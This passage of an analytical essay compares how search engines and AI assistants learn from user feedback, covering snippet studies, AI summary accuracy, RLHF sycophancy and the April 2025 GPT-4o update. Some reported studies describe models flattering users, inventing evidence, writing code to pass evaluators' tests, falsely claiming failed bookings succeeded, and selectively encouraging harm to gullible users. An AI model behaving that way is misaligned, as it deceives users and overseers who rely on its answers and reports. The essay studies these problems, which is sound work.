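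A company could ask people later whether the advice had worked. The replies would be good evidence about a fix for a paper jam, but much weaker evidence about a cold remedy, since most people recover from a cold within a week or two whatever they take. People who took a useless remedy would report success almost as often as those who took a good one, so d would be close to 0 even if everyone replied honestly. To learn which remedy worked, the company would in effect have to run a medical trial on its users, giving different advice to similar people and comparing how quickly they recovered.

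## Single answers on search results pages

Search engines and assistants are different products, with different users and questions. Direct answers, which appear on the search results page itself, allow a cleaner comparison because the engine and the kinds of question stay the same. A direct answer may be a featured snippet, which is a boxed extract from one web page, or an AI summary, which a language model writes from several pages. Either way, one answer appears above the usual links.

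The Washington Post tested an AI summary above the search results on its site in late 2024. According to *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), 26,639 readers saw ordinary search results and 10,922 saw results with an AI answer above them. Both versions used the same articles and retrieval system. The study examined readers' attention and what they consumed, while the evidence on accuracy comes from smaller experiments, mostly on medical questions.

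### Leaving without a click

In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, the Google researchers Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) argued that it was a mistake to treat a search without a click as a failure, as search companies generally did at the time. They defined an abandoned query as one followed by no click and no further query for 24 hours. An abandonment is good if the results page has already given the person what they wanted. For example, someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" and sees the exchange rate has no reason to click.

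A log doesn't record why someone left, so the researchers read samples of abandoned queries and judged why people had probably left. By their estimate, an ideal results page could have answered at most 54.8% of the abandoned queries from American phones and 31.8% of those from American computers. They then checked the pages Google had returned. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, by Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, cites the resulting estimates that 36% of abandoned mobile queries were likely good, compared with 14.3% on desktop. An engine that counted every abandoned mobile query as a failure would therefore be wrong about a third of the time, but it would be wrong more often if it counted them all as successes.

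These judgements are uncertain. One of the Google researchers searched for "iupui" during a basketball game just to find out the university's name, which the results page showed. The team would have classified the query as a search for the university's website. People also abandon searches for reasons unrelated to satisfaction, and *Leaving So Soon?* (2012), a Microsoft study that asked searchers why they had stopped, found that this was true of about one abandonment in five.

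Williams and Kiseleva's team, mostly at Microsoft, looked for better signs of satisfaction in how people read and touch their phones. They gave 60 people five short tasks, such as converting a measurement or finding a sports score, and asked how satisfied they were after each one. To estimate reading time, the team multiplied the time an answer was on screen by the share of the screen it filled. An answer that filled half the screen for ten seconds counted as five seconds of reading.

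Satisfied people tended to swipe less and to spend longer on the answer relative to its size, but the correlations were only about 0.1. A model that combined these clues with information about the query and session identified good and bad abandonments with 75% accuracy. Without the reading and touch data, its accuracy was 73%, and calling every abandonment bad would have been 68% accurate. On a larger set of searches, where outside judges guessed whether the user had been satisfied, the combined model was 68% accurate.

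The researchers left out some useful clues because the engine could manipulate them. For example, if showing a weather box predicted satisfaction, a ranking model might learn to put weather boxes at the top whether or not people wanted them. The type of answer does matter, though. The same group reports in *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2016) that simple answers, such as time zones, satisfied people more than complex ones, such as news.

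All these methods detect whether users are satisfied, not whether the answer is correct. Someone who reads a wrong conversion may spend just as long on it, and swipe just as little, as someone who reads the right one. Leaving without clicking has a positive d only if people are more likely to do it when the answer is correct.

### Wrong answers in featured snippets

Researchers can plant errors in search results to test how people respond to them. Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements*, asked 96 people in Britain about four medical treatments, such as melatonin for jet lag. Participants said whether each treatment worked, looked at a results page and then answered again. Each participant saw one page with ten ordinary results and three pages with a featured snippet above nine results. The results were balanced between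 correct and incorrect ones.

| Top of the page | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| No snippet | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| Correct snippet | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Incorrect snippet | 62.5% | 32.3% |
| Snippet contradicting the person's first answer | 60.4% | 54.2% |

One incorrect snippet roughly halved accuracy. Participants had to rate the credibility of every result, so they presumably at least glanced at extracts that contradicted the snippet. But they couldn't open the pages, and doing so might have helped them decide whether the snippet or the extracts were right.

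A search engine could not have used any of the study's measurements to detect the incorrect snippets. Participants' confidence in their final answers averaged 4.89 out of 7 whether the snippet was correct or incorrect. They spent about 95 seconds on the task with an incorrect snippet and 97 with a correct one, though rating all the results probably took up most of that time.

Participants also rated the incorrect snippets as more credible than the correct ones, at 8.5 versus 6.8 on an 11-point scale. A system that learned from those ratings would have favoured the wrong answers. However, the wording of a few snippets could explain the difference in ratings, because the study used only one correct and one incorrect snippet for each treatment.

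Some of a snippet's influence may come from trust bias, as with any top result. The box seems to add to that influence, since participants rated snippets as more credible than an ordinary result in the same position. Snippets also influence opinions, not only beliefs about medical facts. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) found that people tended to adopt a snippet's position on debated topics such as school uniforms and to use its reasoning in their own arguments.

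People don't always notice a direct answer. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which about 20% of participants were wrong about whether the results page had included an AI summary. People who can't remember seeing a summary are unlikely to report a mistake in it.

### Ten links, an AI summary and a copilot

A newer experiment, reported in *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), let people search more naturally by typing their own queries and opening any result. Each of the 261 participants received one of three medical questions: whether antioxidants help with female infertility, melatonin with jet lag, or traction with low back pain.

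One group saw ten links. A second saw the links with an AI summary above them. The third had the links, the summary and a "copilot", a chatbot that taught people how to judge sources but didn't answer the medical question. The researchers had instructed the model behind the summary to answer that question incorrectly. No group saw a correct summary, so the experiment measures only the effect of a wrong one.

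| | Ten links | Links and wrong summary | Links, wrong summary and copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Results opened, among those who opened any | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.62 |
| Confidence out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

The wrong summary reduced accuracy by almost 23 points, although the links below it were much like those the first group saw. In all three groups, about 39% of the extracts supported only "yes" and 19% only "no". But more than a third of the people who saw the summary without the copilot opened no links, compared with 15% of those who had only links. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers.

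The copilot's effect is less clear. Its group's accuracy was between that of the other two groups, and the difference from the ten-links group was not statistically significant under the study's strict threshold. Most participants talked to the copilot before they searched, for about three minutes on average. One complained to it, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". By the time they searched, participants may have had little patience left for reading pages.

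Across all three groups, 62% of people who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who opened none. Part of this gap arises because the ten-links group, which saw no wrong summary, also opened more results. But this difference between groups explains only about 4 of the 22 points. Opening results may have helped, though people who open them may also be more careful.

Another experiment suggests that getting people to open more pages isn't enough to make their answers more accurate. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Seek and You Shall Find*, gave some of 170 participants search tips beside an ordinary list of results. People who got the tips opened 2.6 results on average, compared with 1.3 for those who didn't, but 73% of both groups answered correctly. The tips seemed to help slightly with harder questions and hurt slightly with easier ones.

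In the three-interface study, 56% of first clicks went to results whose extracts said only "yes", and 2% to results whose extracts said only "no". White had found a similar preference in Bing's logs. The true answer was "no" for antioxidants and traction, and participants answered those questions correctly 42% and 33% of the time, compared with 89% for melatonin. Other results can therefore correct a wrong summary only if people examine them, and people may choose the ones that support it.

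A search engine could easily mistake leaving without a click for success. The share of people who opened nothing rose from 15% with ten links to 36% with the wrong summary, so the engine would count another 21% of searchers as satisfied. Calculating d would also require the share who open nothing after a correct summary. If that were 50%, d would be about 0.14, and if it were 36%, d would be zero. A company could estimate d from its own logs by having experts mark a sample of real summaries as correct or wrong and comparing how often people left without a click after each kind.

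### How often AI summaries appear

Google's AI summaries are now common, but estimates of how common vary widely with the searches tested. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, sent Google the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025. In the United States, the share that produced an AI summary rose from 42% to 67%. Because the queries were identical, the increase must have come from changes at Google.

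*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a broad sample of real queries in December 2025 and got AI summaries for about half. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used trending searches and got summaries much less often. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) submitted health questions in September 2026 and got summaries for almost all of them.

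| Searches | Date | Share with an AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Same queries, United States (Aral and colleagues) | 2024 | 42% |
| Same queries, United States (Aral and colleagues) | 2025 | 67% |
| Sample of real queries (Grossman and colleagues) | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Trending queries (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*) | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Trending queries phrased as questions (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*) | March–April 2026 | 64.7% |
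| Health questions (Agnoli and colleagues) | September 2026 | 96.4% |

None of these figures is the share of all Google searches, because the researchers chose which queries to send and didn't count how often people make each one. Pew's figure of 18% comes closer because it is based on people's actual browsing, but it is older, from March 2025.

AI summaries appear most often where clicks were already a poor guide to accuracy. Worldwide, Aral and colleagues got an AI summary for 60% of queries phrased as questions in 2025, but for only 12% of navigational queries, which are searches for a particular site. People asking about a treatment increasingly see an answer first and may never click a link.

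### How accurate AI summaries are

In the best-known test of accuracy, the AI company Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches for the New York Times, using short factual questions from SimpleQA, a standard set with known answers. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Google's AI summaries were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Between those dates, Google replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2, with Gemini 3. The newer model may explain the whole improvement, and the test can't show whether anything Google learned from users contributed.

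Health questions are harder to score because an answer can be mostly right and still contain a dangerous mistake. Agnoli and colleagues tested Google's summaries on questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set in which physicians wrote marking criteria for each question. A language model graded the summaries against those criteria. Where the criteria included a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of the summaries passed it.

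For 2,065 questions, physicians had also named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the summaries contained at least one of them. One such claim is that blood tests every two weeks are enough for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the summaries that had passed the general check, 28% contained one of these claims, so the error rate for health summaries depends heavily on what counts as an error. These questions were longer than typical searches, with a median of 31 words.

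Support from cited sources was a poor guide to a summary's accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 57% of the checkable statements, but the correlation between this support and a summary's score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01. Summaries without citations scored about as well as those with them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports much better support on trending searches, where the cited pages failed to support 11% of claims. It also reports that the quality of the sources had little to do with whether they supported the claims.

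### When summaries help more than they harm

Planted errors show only the harm that direct answers can do. In the 2022 snippet experiment, a correct snippet left 75.0% of participants with the right answer, compared with 65.6% for ten ordinary results. Whether direct answers make people more accurate overall depends on how often they are wrong. If e is the error rate, the expected share of people who end up with the right answer is:

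accuracy = 75.0% × (1 − e) + 32.3% × e

| Share of snippets that are wrong | Accuracy with snippets | Accuracy with ten links | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.7% | 65.6% | +5.1 points |
| 30% | 62.2% | 65.6% | −3.4 points |

By this calculation, snippets help if fewer than about 22% of them are wrong. Compared with the list, a wrong snippet lowers accuracy by 33 points and a correct one raises it by 9, so it takes between three and four correct snippets to offset a wrong one. At the 9% error rate in Oumi's latest test, direct answers would raise accuracy by about 5.6 points.

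The break-even point is very uncertain, though, because participants happened to know more about the treatments for which they saw no snippet. Their first answers about these treatments were correct 69.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% before a correct snippet and 62.5% before an incorrect one. Using the changes in accuracy instead of the final scores moves the break-even point to about 42%, in which case snippets that were wrong 30% of the time would still do more good than harm.

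The quality of the links also matters. About half the results in this experiment were incorrect, whereas Fernández-Pichel and colleagues found that 80–90% of real search results with a clear answer were correct. A correct summary would help less if the links were better, so summaries would need a lower error rate to be worthwhile. But summaries are probably wrong most often on questions where the pages they draw on are wrong too. People would have got many of those questions wrong anyway, so the summaries would do less harm than the calculation suggests.

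Even if summaries make people more accurate on average, the remaining errors may become harder to find. Someone who believes a wrong summary and leaves doesn't skip a wrong link and click a better one, so the engine loses that evidence of the error.

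## Choosing among existing pages and composing an answer to please

A search engine that learns from clicks can reorder pages but can't change their text, while a model that learns from approval can change the tone, length and confidence of its answers, and whether it agrees with the person asking.

If people like the hobbyist's friendly page about why the ocean is salty, a search engine can put it first, but the geology department's page stays just as dense. An assistant trained on the same preference can write in the hobbyist's friendly style about salt, mortgages and medicines. It can also adapt its answer to the person, saying yes to someone who writes "I heard the salt comes from dead fish, is that right?" and no to someone who doubts the story. Search results also vary with the wording of a query, but a search engine can only show pages that somebody has published.

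### When a pleasant manner helps the correct answer

Suppose users give an answer 1 point for being correct and up to 3 points for its manner, such as warmth and clarity. The geology page gets 1 point and the hobbyist's page gets 3, so a search engine that follows these scores ranks the false page first. An assistant can do better by giving the geologists' explanation in the hobbyist's manner. That answer gets 4 points, while an equally friendly but false answer about fish gets 3, because the two differ only in correctness.

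Now suppose the user already believes the story about fish, and the 3 points are for agreeing with them. A correct answer can't earn those points, however well the assistant writes it, so the wrong answer scores higher, 3 to 1.

| What earns the 3 points | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly style, on existing pages | 1 | 3 |
| Friendly style, in composed answers | 4 | 3 |
| Agreement with a mistaken belief | 1 | 3 |

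Being able to write whatever pleases users can therefore strengthen or weaken the link between approval and correctness. The danger arises when pleasing the user conflicts with being right. Many preferences cause no such conflict, since any answer can have a clear layout or the extra citations that voters like. A preference for confidence is more troublesome, because when the evidence about a medicine is mixed, an accurate answer has to hedge, while a wrong one can sound certain.

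The cancelling also requires that training can change an answer's manner without affecting its content. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper whose title suggests that it sometimes can't: *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

### How training multiplies a preference

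Meta's training on predicted hearts is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the usual way for assistants to learn from people. The reward model is the part that scores replies by predicting what people will like. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this process, in which training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. For a choice between two answers, this gives:

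odds of wrong answer after training = odds before × e^(β × (score of wrong answer − score of correct answer))

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong answer 20% of the time before training, which is odds of 1 to 4. The table applies the formula to the scores above.

| Strength of training (β) | Wrong answers when both can be friendly (3 against 4) | Wrong answers when users reward agreement (3 against 1) |
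|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 40% |
| 1 | 8% | 65% |
| 2 | 3% | 93% |

By this formula, training also chooses among existing answers, in the sense that it only makes them more or less likely. An answer that had no chance before training still has none afterwards, so a preference for the fish story has no effect on a model that never accepts it. But a language model can produce a huge range of combinations of content and tone, including many that no web author has published.

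Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions with known answers and added a mistaken belief or objection from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

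They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the model agree with mistakes more often on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and correct them more often on the other prompts. An average over all the prompts could therefore fail to show that training makes the assistant less accurate on a large minority of them.

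Ratings from an assistant's own users may be more biased than those from hired judges. Users wrote the questions, so they know what they wanted, but they may also believe any mistakes the questions contain. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training on such ratings produces more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

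In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) described his favourite example, which came from Reddit. A user had proposed a business selling "shit on a stick", and ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how an update made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been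 limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive response from users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April. Two days later, after monitoring early use and feedback, it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

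Changing the weights alone can change which answer wins. In the earlier example, users give 1 point for correctness and 3 for agreement. Suppose a separate check adds 5 points for correctness. The correct answer then beats the agreeable wrong one by 6 to 3. If the company counts the users' points three times, the wrong answer wins by 9 to 8.

OpenAI doesn't break down how much each change contributed, and says only that user feedback likely amplified the problem. It describes ChatGPT flattering users, validating their doubts, and encouraging anger and impulsive actions, but doesn't say whether the model's factual answers became less accurate. The episode is therefore good evidence that users can approve of a more sycophantic model in tests, but weaker evidence of how much their ratings made it more sycophantic.

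### Approval without accuracy

Earlier experiments had distinguished approval from accuracy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The other was to write programs. The researchers then paid people to judge whether the models' answers and programs were correct, with bonuses for correct judgments. These evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

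For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on users' side-by-side choices from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, because people checking code tended to write only a few simple tests.

| What the model trained on | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
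|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, users' side-by-side choices | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the reading tasks, approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 points while overall approval rose by only 6 to 9, so approval of correct answers must have risen much less or even fallen, which means d fell during training. The size of the drop is uncertain because Wen and colleagues measured approval of wrong answers only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

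After training, the reading models made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but better at passing the evaluators' tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote for it but only 26.8% of the full set, while the model's program for the same problem before training had passed 58.3%.

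These results are a reason to doubt that a signal with a small positive d is good enough if there is plenty of it. Unlike clicks on a static web page, which don't change what it says, training can make an assistant's wrong answers more persuasive, so the d that a company measures before training may not last.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the assistant to book something such as a flight, but its booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. A real traveller would eventually discover that the booking had failed,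 but only after giving the rating.

The model could also learn to treat users differently. In simulated therapy conversations, some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users gave such rewards, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An auditor who sampled a hundred conversations would expect only two to involve such users.

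The researchers made these users easy to recognise by giving them background descriptions that implied they were gullible or overly dependent on the assistant. Real conversations would usually contain weaker clues. The ratings also came from language models playing users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings don't represent real feedback in every setting. The experiment shows what training can do if some people reward harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how many people do.

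### Ratings for taking the user's side

The best evidence on how real people rate such answers concerns personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The community had decided against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. One writer had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. According to The Decoder, the top human reply explained that people are meant to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

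In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed either to justify their actions or to condemn them. In both experiments, people rated the supportive replies about 9% higher for quality. Those who received supportive replies were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

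If we treat the Reddit verdicts as correct, d was negative in the experiment with imagined disputes, because people gave higher ratings to the replies that contradicted the verdict. But the researchers used only four disputes, chosen because GPT-4o disagreed with Reddit on them. The live conversations had no independent verdict on who was right. The comparison was also extreme, since no participant talked to a neutral assistant, and people may simply dislike being condemned.

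The researchers also varied the tone of the written replies, making some warm and personal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on people's ratings of quality or their willingness to use the assistant again. In the earlier example, this means the extra points came mainly from agreeing with the user, which isn't always possible in a correct answer.

Measuring return visits instead of ratings might not help much either. People who got a supportive reply said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. That was only a stated intention after one exchange, and someone who follows bad advice and loses a friend may feel differently later. Still, the result gives a company no reason to assume that return visits reflect accuracy when ratings don't.

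### Sycophancy in newer models

Cheng and colleagues tested models that are now old. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version of their paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations in which a simulated user pressured the assistant. In one, a user anxious about a performance review pressed the assistant to justify manipulating test data.

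A language model judged the conversations, and the share it found sycophantic ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. About a third of these failures were severe. Rates in ordinary use are probably much lower, because the researchers designed the conversations to provoke sycophancy and favoured those on which another model had failed.

Different instructions greatly reduced the problem, without any further training.

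| Sycophantic conversations | Ordinary instructions | Told to put accuracy first | Told to be accurate and warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |

Putting accuracy first made Gemini and GPT-6 Astra more likely to ignore or misrepresent what people had told them about their feelings and circumstances. In a separate set of 110 conversations, the share with such failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini and from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra. With the instructions to be both accurate and warm, each model tested failed this way in at most two of the 110 conversations.

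So a model can often be both pleasant and correct, as the example with 4 points against 3 requires, but it doesn't always do so by default. The combined instructions may also work less well elsewhere, since Pulipaka and colleagues tuned them to their own scoring rules. The tests also can't show whether user ratings caused the sycophancy, because hired judges can prefer agreement too, and reward models trained on their judgments can give it higher scores.

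Newer models do much better on simpler tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports results from an older sycophancy test that includes false premises and pushback from the user. For models including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 of the 24 sycophancy rates were zero. But under standard instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 went along with the writer's framing in half of a ten-prompt sample from the same kind of Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used. Ten prompts are far too few for a reliable rate. Still, factual claims are much easier to check than verdicts on family quarrels, which may be why developers have made more progress on factual claims.

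### Web authors who write to please

Pressure to please also affects search. Most website owners want visitors, and many earn money from them, so they study what people search for and click on. People searching medical questions tend to prefer "yes", so a page that recommends a remedy may attract more visitors than one that explains why it doesn't work. Content farms took this to an extreme by publishing large numbers of cheap articles to match popular searches. The pages available on the web can therefore shift toward what people want to hear, even though the search engine can't rewrite them.

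A search engine that ranks by clicks adds to this pressure, but its owner has good reason to fight it. In 2011, for example, Google changed its ranking to push down low-quality sites such as content farms. Prospect may be right that marketers adapted faster than engineers could respond, but marketers and engineers at least wanted different things. With an assistant, the same company applies the pressure and would have to resist it. If it rewards approval, its training process searches for whatever wording users approve of, and does so far more systematically than a web author who watches visitor numbers.

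The web also has authors who don't write for clicks. The geology department will probably keep its page online even if hardly anyone reads it, so a search engine that later gets better at ranking can still find it. By contrast, training an assistant on approval can change its answers for everyone at once. The company can keep an older version, as OpenAI did, but it won't know to restore it until it notices the problem.

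The contrast isn't absolute, because makers of assistants can also try to reduce sycophancy. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, to be less sycophantic. According to the system card, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the company scored replies for sycophancy in conversations typical of real use and included that score in the training reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant advances in minimising sycophancy.

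### Training on checked answers

Developers can define a good answer by measures other than user approval. They can train on code that passes thorough tests, mathematical proofs checked by software, answers marked by experts, or scores from other models. Users' ratings could then influence tone and layout, while these checks determine content. This is the best reason to think an assistant can learn to please users without becoming less accurate.

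Wen and colleagues tested the idea by training their models on correctness instead of approval. The models gave more correct answers, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had when the models were trained on approval. Overall approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, people found the explanations unconvincing and often said they were unsure, because the training had rewarded the right choice but not a clear argument for it. A company that judged this model only by users' reactions might have rejected it, even though it was more accurate.

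A company can also keep training on users' approval but subtract points when an answer agrees with a mistake. When a user believes the fish story, the wrong answer scores 3 and the right one scores 1, so a penalty of 2 points makes them equal. Training then leaves the share of wrong answers at 20%, and a larger penalty would reduce it. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in their idealised model, the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy does so while changing training's other effects as little as possible. But the company has to know when the user is mistaken, and it can't reliably learn that from users' ratings.

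The checks also have weaknesses. Wen and colleagues screened their evaluators and paid them more for correct judgements, but the evaluators still approved many wrong answers. Paying people to check therefore isn't enough if they have only a few minutes. Williams and colleagues used language models to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the assistant learned subtler manipulation. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against training on the scores from their own test, because a model could learn to satisfy the judge without becoming less sycophantic.

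Programs can check code and mathematics thoroughly, but users can often find mistakes in these subjects themselves. Programs can't settle who was right in a quarrel, the kind of question on which Cheng and colleagues found that people rewarded agreement. Expert marking could make a large difference for medical facts, since physicians can often judge answers that patients seldom can. But if assistants become accurate in this way, it will be mostly because of the checks, and premise 5 of the argument from search, that assistants will become accurate by learning from their users, will still lack support.

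### How much weight user ratings get

Companies differ in how directly they train on what users like, as Meta's hearts and *CharacterFlywheel* illustrate. OpenAI has described how its approach changed after April 2025, but gave no numbers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. A few days later, it said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when tests on users looked good. By August, according to *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It also said it looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly.

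A longer horizon should help when advice has consequences that people notice. Someone whose $30,000 business fails may stop trusting the assistant that praised the idea. A longer horizon will help less when people never discover the mistake, such as a false belief about why the ocean is salty.

Users still influence ChatGPT's manner. When people complained that GPT-5 felt too formal, OpenAI made it warmer and added small touches such as "Good question". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an announcement in which the company said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. This is roughly the arrangement in which a pleasant manner cancels out, with users' feedback shaping the style and separate tests checking the content. It works only if those tests catch what users overlook, which OpenAI's tests failed to do in April 2025.

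## Follow-up messages and the parts of an assistant they can correct

A company can't tell from a thumbs-down what was wrong with an answer, but it might be able to tell from the user's next message. If an assistant says that the ocean's salt comes from decayed fish, the user can write back, "No, most of it comes from rocks." A company can't identify an error like that from a click on a search result, so follow-up messages could give assistants an advantage over search engines.

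### What people write back

Many follow-ups reveal much less. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) divides feedback in chats into praise and four kinds of complaint: correcting the answer, saying it is wrong, rephrasing the question, and asking for something missing. The table adds silence and compares each with its nearest equivalent in search.

| What the user does | Example | Nearest equivalent in search | Evidence of a factual error |
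|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the answer | "No, it comes from rocks" | None | Names the error and offers a replacement |
| Says it is wrong | "That can't be right" | Going straight back to the results | Suggests an error but doesn't locate it |
| Rephrases the question | "I meant the salt in the sea" | A reworded query | Usually points to a misunderstanding |
| Asks for more | "Which rocks?" | A narrower query | Little, since the first answer may be right |
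| Gives thanks | "Great, thanks" | A satisfied click | None, since wrong answers can satisfy too |
| Writes nothing | | Leaving without a click | None on its own |

The closest searchers usually come to complaining is rewording their query. If someone searches for "why is the sea salty" and then for "where does ocean salt come from", the engine can treat the second query as a sign that the first results were disappointing. But the person may have read a good page and moved on to a new question. Searchers also have little reason to type a correction, because a list of links isn't itself a claim.

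A user's thanks can reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read some of these conversations, they saw users praising the model for going along with improper requests.

Mouse and eye movements may provide some evidence from people who write nothing. Chang and colleagues used their workers' movements to help train eight language models, which raised the average gain in quality scores from 0.12 to 0.35. The scores measured how good the answers seemed, not whether they were true. Workers looked more at the beginning of an answer than at the rest, and some barely read the answers, so an error in the last paragraph might have no effect on their movements.

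### When the correction is wrong

Users correct only the errors they notice, and someone who believes the story about fish may "correct" an accurate answer about rocks. Let n be the chance that a user objects to a wrong answer, and m the chance that they object to a correct one. If a company treats the absence of an objection as a favourable signal, then:

d = (1 − m) − (1 − n) = n − m

The table shows two invented cases in which 30% of the answers are wrong.

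| | Wrong answers that draw an objection (n) | Correct answers that draw an objection (m) | d | Share of objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code the user runs | 40% | 2% | 0.38 | 90% |
| Medical facts | 5% | 4% | 0.01 | 35% |

For code, nearly all the objections are justified. For medical facts, d is still slightly positive, but most objections are mistaken because correct answers outnumber wrong ones. An assistant that accepted every objection would abandon more correct medical answers than wrong ones. This is a realistic worry, since Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often prefer replies that agree with a user's mistake.

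Unlike a click, even a mistaken correction contains a claim someone can check. A company could look up whether the salt comes from rocks before training on the user's message. It would then use the message to find a possible error and the check to decide who was right.

### How often people complain

Liu and colleagues studied two public collections of chats. LMSYS users were mostly comparing models on a test website, while WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, most of it negative.

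Feedback is probably less common in everyday use. An earlier study had already found feedback in the LMSYS conversations, and the 34 WildChat conversations were long, averaging about six user messages each. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model's labels for 88,920 WildChat conversations, of which about 12% contained signs of dissatisfaction and 5% contained signs of satisfaction.

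Automatic labels add their own errors. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini look for feedback in the conversations they had labelled by hand. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models may do better, but some feedback is hard for people to classify too.

### Training on complaints

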